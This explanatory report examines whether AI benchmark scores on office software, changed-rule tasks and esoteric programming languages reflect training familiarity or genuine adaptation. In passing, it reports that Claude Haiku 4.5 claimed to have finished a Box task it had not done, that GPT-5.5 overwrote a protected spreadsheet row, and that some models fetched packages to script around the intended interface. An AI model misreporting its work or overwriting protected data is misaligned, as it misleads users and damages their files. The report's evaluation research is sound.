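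Developers also train directly for office work. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to make slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow professional conventions in law, sales, finance and accounting, according to its launch announcement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that OpenAI trained the model to follow templates that professionals supply. Because the model had this training, its improvement on GDPval v2 can't show how much better it became at work with unfamiliar conventions.

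The same is true of operating software. Fortune (2026) quotes Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, on how far the company has come from "aspirationally training for computer use". OpenAI describes "targeted training for professional environments" for GPT-6 Astra. "Environments" could mean workplaces in general, or it could mean copies of workplace software, since in reinforcement learning an environment is the simulated setting in which a model practises.

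Copies of popular software exist and are well suited to training. HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* describes REAL, a set of 112 tasks on replicas of major websites such as Amazon and DoorDash. Separate reward functions check whether the agent found the right information and took the right actions. REAL is a benchmark, but a developer could use the same replicas and rewards for reinforcement learning. XLANG Lab has also released its tasks, self-hosted websites and records of agents' attempts.

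OpenAI has clearly described practice with office documents and computer use, but it hasn't identified the applications, so its statements don't establish that any leading laboratory trained on copies of particular products. If a laboratory did train a model on a replica of Gmail, the model could do well on new Gmail tasks even if none of them appeared in its training data, and its score would be a poor guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar email program.

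### Scripts in place of clicks

A high OSWorld score might also come from skill at programming, the subject that models have practised most. Epoch AI inspected every task in the original benchmark and found that about 15% need only a terminal, the text window for typing commands. In another 30%, the model could replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. Almost half the benchmark therefore requires little or no use of the graphical interface.

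One OSWorld task is to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would do this in LibreOffice Calc, but a model can find out which file is open and edit it with a short Python script, and the checking script will accept the result. Epoch AI saw models work this way, including some that had no tool for running code but downloaded the necessary Python packages anyway. Models with code-running tools scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard.

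On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 similarly spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and direct file edits, compared with about 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, which spent another 37% on the graphical interface. GPT-5.5's approach is efficient but sometimes goes wrong. In a purchase-order task, the model edited the spreadsheet file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new rows below it.

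Scripting can't account for all of Claude Fable 5's 86.0% score on OSWorld, because over half the tasks need substantial use of the interface. A script is also a good way to fill in a spreadsheet. But a rise in the score could come from better programming, better use of the interface or both.

Epoch AI also found that about 10% of OSWorld tasks had serious errors and roughly another 10% depended on live websites, so scores should be compared with care. XLANG Lab changed most of the task instructions in July 2025, so part of any improvement over time could come from corrections to the test.

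Many instructions were ambiguous too. One task is to align text boxes on three slides to the right, centre and left, which could mean moving either the boxes or the text inside them. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was clear. They noticed that the more familiar a reviewer was with the usual standards for slides, images or code, the less likely they were to find an instruction hopelessly ambiguous. Models may benefit in the same way if they have seen thousands of requests about slides and learned what people usually mean by "align".

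### Agent-Diff: taking away the documentation

None of the results so far separates knowledge of the software from the ability to do the task. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) comes closer by testing nine models on 224 tasks with and without the software's documentation. The tasks involve Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar.

The agent controls each service through its API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program uses to operate another. In one task, it has to create a calendar for an astronomy group, give a co-organiser permission to edit it, schedule two events (one at a time when another member is free), and delete an old event. The agent writes code that sends commands to a copy of the service. It can read the replies and try again for up to 40 turns. The testers compare the service's database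 before and after the task, and give a score of zero if they find any unexpected change.

Without documentation, the model receives only the name of the service, its web address and general instructions. It has to know the right command and the names of the required fields, or work them out by trial and error. The score without documentation and the gain from adding it are therefore rough estimates of what the model already knew about the service and what it was missing, respectively.

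The estimate is rough because many APIs share conventions, so a model can guess a command it has never seen and use error messages to correct a bad guess. A model can also fail for other reasons, such as poor planning. The gain is more informative than the score because it compares the same model on the same tasks.

Even without documentation, DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 88.1 out of 100 and Devstral-2512 scored 86.0. Llama-4-Scout scored lowest, at 38.0. Agents received partial credit according to how many of the required changes they made. Adding the documentation for the relevant service raised the average score by only 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. The proportion of tasks completed in full rose more clearly, by 7.0 percentage points. It rose by 14.0 points for Box and just 0.5 for Slack.

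Box also provided a natural experiment. In July 2025, the company introduced Hubs, a new way of organising content, with new API commands. Most of the models' training data ended before then. Pysklo and colleagues compared the 13 tasks that use Hubs with the other 35 Box tasks:

| Box tasks | Number of tasks | Average score without documentation | Average gain from documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
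| Hubs | 13 | 54.1 | 19.0 |
| Other features | 35 | 73.1 | 3.4 |

With the documentation, the average score on the Hub tasks rose to about 73, the same level as the other Box tasks without documentation. A few thousand words of instructions made up for the lack of prior training, at least on average. The two models with the best overall scores gained the most on the Hub tasks, about 31 points each, while their scores on the other Box tasks fell slightly. Their high scores on familiar features did not show how much they would need documentation for a new one.

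In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise research files into a Box hub. Without documentation, it tried Collections, the closest Box feature it knew. It received empty replies, found only a list of favourites and reported that it had finished. With the documentation, it created the hub, added the files and checked the contents.

This is some of the best direct evidence that office benchmarks can measure prior knowledge of popular products. But 13 tasks are very few, and the 95% range for the average gain runs from about 10 to 31 points. Not every model fits the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash gained 0.4 points on the Hub tasks and 7.4 on the others, while Llama-4-Scout gained about the same on both. The nine models also don't include the strongest now available, which might be better at working out a new API by trial and error.

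The Hub commands also follow the same general style as the rest of Box, and the documentation explains them, whereas many in-house tools have poor manuals or none. The commands may therefore have been easier for the models to use than those of entirely new software.

Models can struggle to use the information they need even when they have it, and more documentation sometimes lowered their scores. When the agents received the manuals for all four services, the average score on Linear fell by 4.0 points, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell by 14.9. Some models also did worse with just the relevant manual. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, lost 11.9 points on Google Calendar.

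### Popular and specialist software

If familiarity matters, models should do worse on specialist software than on popular software with similar functions. The available tests don't settle this. In ScreenSpot-Pro, the model has to point to the right part of a screenshot from a professional application. TechRadar reported scores of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best models can evidently find the right button in specialist software most of the time, but using the software also requires knowing what the button does and when to press it.

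The OSWorld 2.0 tasks test that kind of knowledge. In FreeCAD, agents read the measurements from an engineering drawing and built a support bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry. In WPS, an office suite, agents had to make an animation with the Morph feature. GPT-5.5 produced a series of rendered frames and Claude Opus 4.7 produced approximate picture objects, so neither used the feature properly.

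Unfamiliar software may not explain both failures. FreeCAD tasks also require precise spatial reasoning, which might cause trouble in any design program. PowerPoint has a Morph feature too, so giving the same agents the same task there would help show whether unfamiliar software was the problem. OSWorld 2.0 runs on Linux and doesn't include that comparison.

No published study appears to give agents the same office task in two applications with the same functions, one popular and one obscure. In *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, Ellis (2026) describes a newer benchmark that covers Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Agents were significantly more reliable on some platforms than on others. This could be because they are more familiar with those platforms, but it could also be because the tasks or the platforms themselves differ.

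Epoch AI cites a study by Wang and colleagues suggesting that the skill models gain from training on one operating system only partly carries over to another. Models trained on two systems did better on the first than models trained on the first alone. But models trained only on the first did worse on the second than models trained directly on the second.

### Testing an office assistant on office software

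A company whose staff use Slack and spreadsheets might reasonably consider this concern irrelevant. It benefits from an AI product's familiarity with those tools, so a test that removed that familiarity would underestimate how useful the product is to the company.

This is a good argument for GDPval and OSWorld as tests of office work, and it would justify making them more realistic. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with colleagues. OSWorld uses LibreOffice, though far more people use Microsoft Office. Epoch AI suspects that this makes little difference, and that scores may even understate models' ability with more popular software if developers focus on that software.

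OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* product page also advertises work with a company's internal tools. Success with Gmail is weaker evidence that the model can use those tools, because it probably can't draw on tutorials for them.

OSWorld 2.0 includes some work of this kind. In 22 of its 108 tasks, the agent has to follow a supplied guide, such as the rules for the reimbursement website. Agents did better on these tasks than on the four kinds where they scored lowest, which required them to infer missing information, keep track of many items, reconcile conflicting sources or respond to changes. For a company with its own software and a decent manual, an agent's ability to keep track of a long job may matter more than whether it has seen the software before.

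## Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Researchers can create a matched pair by changing one rule of a familiar task. The steps of the solution stay the same, so a model that knows the general method should do about as well on both versions, while a model that has only learned the usual version should do worse on the changed one.

Addition is a simple example. In base ten, 27 + 62 = 89. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. The right-hand column is 7 + 2, or nine, so it becomes 0 with 1 to carry. The left-hand column is 2 + 6 + 1, also nine, so it becomes 0 with another 1 to carry. The answer is 100. In base ten, the same sum is 25 + 56 = 81, which is written as 100 in base nine.

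Someone adding from habit would still write 89, which can't be right because base nine has no digit 9. A sum like 21 + 34 wouldn't show whether the person had switched to base nine, since the answer is 55 in both base nine and base ten.

### GPT-4 under changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this method on 11 tasks and four models, the strongest being OpenAI's GPT-4. A model could fail a changed task just because it had misread the new rule, so the researchers also asked an easier question about each rule. For base nine, they asked which number comes after a given one (30 comes after 28).

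The table shows some of GPT-4's results when it was prompted to think step by step. The compass result is an average over three rotations.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual version | Changed version | Easy question about the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out the result of a Python program | Lists start at position 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
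| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | Two cards must share a number and the third must differ | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Give the coordinates of objects | Compass directions rotated | 98.0% | 15.3% | 100% |
| Draw logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

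GPT-4 nearly always answered an easy question about the changed rule correctly, but often failed to apply that rule in the full task. In chess, it judged whether openings were legal with 53.6% accuracy, which is barely better than guessing because half of the openings were legal.

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write programs for HumanEval in the version of Python that counts from 1. Its score fell from 87.4% to 68.2% across all 164 problems. But for many of them, a program written for ordinary Python passes under either rule. On the 53 problems where the rule makes a difference, the score fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. A test that mixes the two kinds of problem will understate the effect of the change.

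GPT-4 could partly adapt to base nine. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base ten with the same number of examples. The gap was wider for longer numbers. On four-digit sums without examples, it scored 83.4% in base ten and 14.6% in base nine.

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 82.3% of sums right in base eight and 23.4% in base nine. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average than in base ten, which could make them harder, but the same is true of base eight. The likely explanation for the gap is that base eight appears more often in text about computing. Similarly, among altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with drop D, which many guitarists use.

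### Frequency in the training data

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues had already measured the effect of frequency directly in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). They tested models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, so they could count how often the terms in each question appeared in the training data. The models did better on tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion when the terms were more common. In some cases, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of terms than for the rarest tenth.

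Common numbers are often small or round, so part of this gap may exist because sums with them are easier. But addition works the same way for every number, so a model that had fully learned the rule should show a much smaller gap. These early models seem to have partly memorized particular sums.

Facts such as a person's birthplace usually can't be worked out from a general rule. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned the people, places or things in both a trivia question and its answer. Models were more accurate when there were more of these documents, and the researchers found both correlational and causal evidence for the link. They estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on rarely documented facts. Letting a model look up relevant documents made it less dependent on what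 it had seen in training.

In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of this research, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude that scaling has raised average performance but that failures on rare and specialised knowledge persist.

### Unlikely answers and rare tasks

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) attributes such effects to how language models learn. A model trained to predict the next word should be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. It should also do better at tasks that are common in its training data. The paper's experiments supported both predictions. For example, models were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list formed a likely sequence.

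The same team then gave several of the original tasks to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). One task was to decode a shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for any message, but o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 92% when the hidden message was a likely piece of text to 47% when it was an unlikely one.

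The model o1-preview did much better than earlier models at rare tasks. Each of five tasks had a common version and a rare one, such as forming an acronym from the first letter of each word or from the second. Earlier models had large gaps between their scores on the two versions of at least some tasks, while o1-preview scored about the same on both. On acronyms, it got 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one.

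McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks had become too easy to show a difference, so they made two of them harder. Sorting words is harder when they all start with the letter *i*. On such lists, o1-preview was substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. It was also better at decoding the common 13-place shift cipher than the rare 12-place one when the message was not a very likely sequence of words.

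A model can also need more work to do a rare task without making more mistakes. On acronyms, o1-preview scored nearly perfectly but wrote far more reasoning tokens for the second-letter version. The agent working on the disguised Django project also found the fix, but only after a much longer search.

### How much of the gap remains

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The student has to work out the grammar and translate new sentences. A model that has read a lot of Welsh can translate directly, without working out the grammar from the examples.

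To prevent that, the researchers changed the spelling and kept the grammar. They replaced letters consistently within each problem, using separate rules for each one so that it stayed solvable. In Turkish, for instance, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. The altered spelling has to keep such pairs of vowels together, or the pattern would disappear. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and found that the same reasoning led to the answers.

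The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but the highest score on the altered ones was 48%, by GPT-5. The drop tended to be larger for widely spoken languages, reaching 59 points on a Japanese problem and 57 on an Italian one. Item contamination can't explain the whole drop, because four models also did worse on altered versions of five new problems that the olympiad had not yet put online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, fell from 25% to 20%.

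Unusual spellings also make a model split words into unusual tokens, which might itself cause errors. When the researchers separated every letter in the text they gave a model called Aya 23, its scores fell. This is only weak evidence against this explanation, because Aya 23 solved under 10% of the problems in any form.

Programming offers a stricter comparison. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) describes tests in which models received written rules for a small language and had to apply them to programs. One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, and another replaced those symbols with new ones. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) describes a similar test in which the plus sign subtracts and the minus sign adds, "less than" means "greater than", and "and" means "or".

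Swapping the meanings of familiar symbols lowered scores far more than introducing new symbols. Both versions require the model to follow the supplied rules, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference. The symbols' old meanings interfered with the new ones. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step helped with the standard rules but not with the swapped ones. Reasoning models did substantially better when given the rules in writing, while other models often did worse.

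A model that makes mistakes when the meaning of a plus sign is reversed might have no trouble with a completely new symbol. Changed-rule tests are therefore a better guide to how a model will handle a product that resembles one it knows than to how it will handle an entirely new one. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed with a familiar-looking product when it confused Box's new Hubs with the older Collections.

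The strongest recent models can follow simple redefinitions almost perfectly. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 questions that give a familiar word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0%. Without the definition, the two OpenAI models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so the definition changed their answers. However, the questions date from 2023, and newer models may have been trained on them.

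Wu and Xiao also wrote questions about an imaginary trading desk and restaurant group, and withheld the definitions of the terms they used. GPT-6 Astra got 36.5% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words with their usual meaning. A human reader could easily make the same mistake, since there may be no sign that a common word has a special meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash often gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked. Its accuracy on these scenarios rose from 70% to 97% when it received the definitions.

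One real contract uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names on an attached list. In the real contracts, definitions like this corrected only about half the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the test, because a model wrote the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13.

Models don't always follow a new definition, even when it is clearly stated. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports that one later sentence could weaken or even reverse a redefinition's effect on a model's predictions. A long manual contains many sentences that might do this.

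GPT-4 lost 60 points when adding in base nine, while GPT-6 Astra makes almost no errors on one-step redefinitions. The two tests are too different to show a trend, but simple rule changes are clearly much less of an obstacle than they were in 2023. Harder problems still produced a large gap in 2025, when the best score on LingOly-TOO fell by about a fifth. That study did not include GPT-6 Astra or the latest Claude models, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remains in them.

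### People also do worse

People also make mistakes when a convention changes. An experienced Python programmer would probably make errors for a while in a language that numbers list items from 1. Wu, Qiu and their co-authors argue that people can adapt if they have enough time to think and correct themselves, but they did not test this on people.

Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people up to 45 minutes each to solve one of six relatively easy olympiad problems. Scores averaged 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the altered one. The researchers recruited people who spoke only English and chose obscure languages, so a loss of useful knowledge probably explains little of this 5.7-point drop. People seem to have spent less time on the altered problems, perhaps because the strange spellings put them off.

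The paper gives the models' average drop on these problems as 8.6 points in the main text and 12.8 in the appendix. Subtracting the human drop leaves about 3 or 7 points that might come from the models' knowledge of the languages. The estimate is also rough because only half the participants scored above random guessing. Still, the comparison suggests that some of the drop on a changed task comes from the change itself, and that testers should measure that part in people or in models with no relevant experience.

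The human comparison matters most for deciding whether a model reasons less flexibly than people do. But a company that wants to use a model with an unfamiliar tool needs to know how much worse the model will do than with a familiar one, even if a new employee would struggle too.

### Reusing a procedure

A model can depend on its training data without having seen the answer there. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates how much models' answers would change if particular documents had counted for less in training. For reasoning questions, the influential documents more often showed how to solve a similar problem than contained the answer.

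Retrieval and reasoning are not always easy to separate. A model that has never seen 27 + 62 might still solve it by retrieving and applying column addition, a procedure it learned from thousands of worked examples. A child who learns addition at school does much the same, and few people would call that reciting.

A model that has learned to "carry when a column reaches ten" can solve every sum in base ten, while one that has learned to "carry when a column reaches the base" can also solve sums in base nine. Both procedures give the same answers in base ten, so only a test in another base can show which one a model has learned. GPT-4's results fall between what the two procedures would produce. It sometimes applied the new rule, doing so more often after seeing examples and less reliably as the numbers grew longer.

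Success in base nine isn't conclusive either, because many textbooks explain number bases. A model could also convert the numbers to base ten, add them and convert the result back, which would be sensible but would rely on the familiar procedure instead of changing it. Test designers can make such shortcuts less useful by inventing a rule or altering a tool's manual.

Much professional work probably consists of applying known procedures to new cases, and a model that does this reliably is useful well beyond the examples in its training data. It is harder to handle a tool or problem for which no known procedure works. Changed-rule tests provide little evidence of whether a model can do this, because they alter only one part of a known procedure.

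## Rare programming languages: one set of problems, two opposite results

A model that has to follow one changed rule in Python can still use almost everything else it knows about Python. It can use much less of that knowledge if the whole language is replaced. Researchers have tested models this way with esoteric programming languages. People invent these languages to play with strange ideas, to make programming difficult or to amuse, according to the Esolang wiki's page *Esoteric programming language*. Hardly anyone uses them for real work, so training corpora probably contain little code in them, and model developers have no commercial reason to add more.

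Two studies from the research lab Lossfunk used the same problems and got opposite results. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), which first appeared in March, tested how well five models could write programs in five esoteric languages. The best score in any language was 11%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), which appeared in June, gave agents a workspace where they could save files and run code. An agent using GPT-5.4 solved 319 of 320 problems.

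### Adding two numbers in Brainfuck and Befunge-98

Brainfuck, created by Urban Müller in 1993, has eight commands that act on a row of memory cells. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The language has no variables or functions, and it reads and prints single characters, not numbers.

Sharma and Chopra give this program as a model's first attempt to add two numbers:

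`,>,[<+>-]<.`

Suppose the input is `5 7`. Computers store each character as a number, such as 53 for "5" and 32 for a space.

| Symbols | What happens |
|---|---|
| `,` | Reads "5" and stores 53 in the first cell |
| `>` | Moves to the second cell |
| `,` | Reads the space and stores 32 |
| `[` | Starts a loop that repeats until the second cell is zero |
| `<+` | Moves to the first cell and adds 1 |
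| `>-` | Moves to the second cell and subtracts 1 |
| `]` | Ends the loop |
| `<.` | Moves to the first cell and prints the character with that number |

The first cell now holds 53 + 32 = 85, so the program prints "U". The right answer is 12. A correct program has to skip the space, turn the characters into numbers, and turn the sum back into characters. It also has to handle minus signs, and one of the tests is 999 + 1, which doesn't fit in a single cell. (The error messages that the paper prints for this program don't match what it would do, so the example may not be an exact record of a run.)

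Befunge-98 can read whole numbers, so its version is much simpler:

`&&+.@`

Each `&` reads a number and puts it on a stack, `+` replaces the top two numbers with their sum, `.` prints the result, and `@` ends the program. Even a program this simple can fail the benchmark, because `.` also prints a space after the number and the benchmark requires an exact match.

Larger Befunge programs are harder because the code is a two-dimensional grid. The computer starts at the top left and moves right, but the symbols `^`, `v`, `<` and `>` send it up, down, left or right. The symbol `_` sends it right if the top number on the stack is zero and left if it isn't. Inserting a symbol in one row can break a path that crosses it.

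The other three languages are just as odd. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables and builds everything, including numbers, out of functions. A Shakespeare program is a play in which "a cat" is worth 1, each adjective doubles the value, and "Speak your mind" prints a character.

### Writing programs without a workspace

The 80 problems come in four difficulty tiers of 20. An easy problem might be to find the length of a piece of text, and a medium one to compute a factorial. The harder tiers include checking whether brackets balance and finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. A program gets credit only if its output is exactly right in all six tests.

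Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting (xhigh), OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They used five prompting strategies:

- The model reads the language's documentation and the problem, then writes the program once.
- It also sees three solved examples.
- It can revise its program up to five times after seeing the test results.
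- It revises with the help of a separate critic model.
- One model plans the solution, another writes the code, and a third criticises it.

In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems, while Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79. The paper's table doesn't include o4-mini. In the esoteric languages, the best scores across all models and strategies were 11.2% in Befunge-98, 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and zero in Whitespace. No model solved any problem above the easy tier in these languages.

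The problems are the same in every language, and the Python scores show that the models knew how to solve them. When GPT-5.4 wrote in Brainfuck or Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid code, but many gave the wrong output. In the other three languages, 70–100% of its attempts failed before they could run.

The solved examples hardly helped. The paper reports an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but its table implies a gain of only 0.25 points, from 26 to 31 solved problems out of 2,000 across all the models and languages.

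According to an appendix, the three examples for each language were problems from the benchmark. A model that copied them would score 3.75%, but 20 of the 25 combinations of model and language scored lower. Either the models often failed to repeat a program in their prompt, or they did not receive the examples as the appendix describes.

The conference abstract for *EsoLang-Bench* concludes from this that examples mainly bring out what a model learned in training and do not teach it anything new. The evidence for such a strong conclusion is thin. Scores with and without examples did not differ by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.505), but a real benefit would be hard to detect when almost every score is close to zero.

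Examples can help when the language is closer to one the model knows. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. Sharma and Chopra report that in that study, examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. They attribute the gain to Pyth's similarity to Python.

The zero for Whitespace may partly come from how the researchers ran the test. Whitespace is supposed to ignore visible characters, a rule included in the paper's own description of the language. But according to another appendix, the models kept adding visible characters, and the interpreter (the software that runs the programs) rejected any program that contained them. Many of these programs would have failed anyway, because the spaces in an English sentence also count as code.

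The *EsoLang-Bench* project page takes the gap between Python and the esoteric languages as evidence that models rely on memorised training data, not genuine reasoning, to write code. The June study makes that hard to believe, at least for GPT-5.4.

### The same problems with a workspace

Sharma and colleagues kept four of the five languages, dropping Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems for a language in a single session, with a short reference card for that language. It could test its programs any number of times, keep files from one problem to the next, and submit up to three solutions per problem.

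The earlier study also tested two of the models. The table compares their best scores in that study, across all five prompting strategies, with their scores as agents.

| Language | GPT-5.4, without workspace | GPT-5.4, as agent | Kimi K2.5, without workspace | Kimi K2.5, as agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.3% |
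| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4's low scores in March therefore showed what the model could do in these languages with a few attempts and no tools of its own, rather than the limit of its ability.

The agents received less information about the tests than the models in the earlier study, so better information can't explain the improvement. In that study, a model revising its program received the input, the expected output and its own output for all six tests. (The paper also states that the test cases never enter the prompt, which can only be true of the strategies without revision.) The agents never received the inputs or expected outputs of the official tests and had to write their own tests.

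The comparison is imperfect because the documentation and at least one interpreter differed. A sample Shakespeare program in the March paper sets a character's value with "You are 72", while the reference card in the June paper lists the same line as invalid. But such differences are unlikely to explain a rise from 2.5% to 100%, let alone similar rises in three other languages.

The agents' scores also differed far more from each other than their scores on SWE-bench Verified.

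| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% | 73.3% |
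| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 76.8% |

The six agents score within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, a set of Python bug fixes, but their scores on the esoteric languages span 88.4 points. Kimi K2.5 is less than three points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 75 points behind on the esoteric languages.

Sharma and colleagues ran every combination of agent and language three times, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than two. The models ran in different harnesses, with the Claude models in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex and Kimi in OpenCode. But when the researchers moved Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to OpenCode for Brainfuck and Befunge-98, each solved only one or two fewer of the 80 problems.

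They did not make the same check for Kimi, which ran only in OpenCode. The appendix lists the model as `kimi-k2-thinking`, so the run may have used a different Kimi model from the one whose SWE-bench score the paper quotes. GPT-5.4 mini ran at a medium reasoning setting and the full GPT-5.4 at the highest, so the gap between them does not reflect model size alone.

A wide spread of scores doesn't by itself make a test better at measuring general ability. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are close together partly because its faulty tasks limit how high a fair score can go. The 80 problems in an esoteric language also rely on many of the same skills. An agent that works out how to read, add and print numbers in Brainfuck can reuse that work in dozens of later problems, while an agent that never does will fail nearly all of them. One early success or failure can therefore greatly change the final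 score.

### Python programs that write Brainfuck

According to the logs, Opus 4.6, one of the strongest agents, wrote short programs by hand for the first three Brainfuck problems. The fourth problem was to add two numbers. Opus wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck, but the submission failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests.

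Sharma and colleagues call this metaprogramming. The Python program, or generator, keeps track of the pointer and gives names to the memory cells, which Brainfuck doesn't do. Suppose the pointer is at cell 2 and the agent wants to store the number 3 in cell 5. The generator does this in three steps:

1. It works out that cell 5 is three places to the right and writes `>>>`.
2. It writes `[-]`, a loop that subtracts 1 until the cell is empty.
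3. It writes `+++`.

An agent can combine such pieces into larger ones. Opus stored each digit of a number in its own cell and wrote functions for adding digits and carrying, much as people do on paper. When a test failed, it fixed the Python functions and regenerated the Brainfuck. It reused the library for the rest of the session.

A transcript from a separate session shows the library growing. To find the least common multiple of two numbers, Opus combined multiplication with code it had written earlier for the greatest common divisor. In another problem, it had to decide whether one string was a rotation of another, as "cdab" is of "abcd". The usual method is to search for one string inside two copies of the other joined end to end. Opus judged that this search would be difficult in Brainfuck and planned to try every rotation instead.

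The prompt did not suggest any of this. To measure its effect, the researchers repeated the Brainfuck and Befunge-98 sessions with the two strongest agents and required them to write the target language directly. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both agents also did much worse on Befunge-98.

To enforce the rule in this ablation, the researchers took away the agents' access to the command line. Besides losing the generators, the agents could no longer run other helper scripts, such as ones that try a program on many inputs. Some of the drop probably comes from losing those other scripts.

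The agents needed to write the generator in a general-purpose language they already knew well, but it didn't have to be Python. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators written in JavaScript and 79 with generators written in Rust. Opus solved 63 with JavaScript but only 55 with Rust.

Strong agents took the same approach to Whitespace, writing a generator before attempting the first problem. Ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt Whitespace files by changing the spacing, so a generator is nearly necessary. The generators may be the main reason Whitespace went from the lowest score in one study to the highest in the other. In Shakespeare, whose programs consist of ordinary English sentences, strong agents mostly wrote the code directly.

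### Advice, helper code and extra test runs

The weaker agents could also have used generators, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether they simply lacked the idea. The researchers summarised Opus's methods in a page or two of advice, which told the agents to write a Python generator, store numbers digit by digit, test unusual inputs, and fix errors in the generator rather than in the Brainfuck it produced. In another version, they added helper code taken mainly from Opus's sessions, but no solved problems.

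| Agent and language | Problems solved alone | With written advice | With advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
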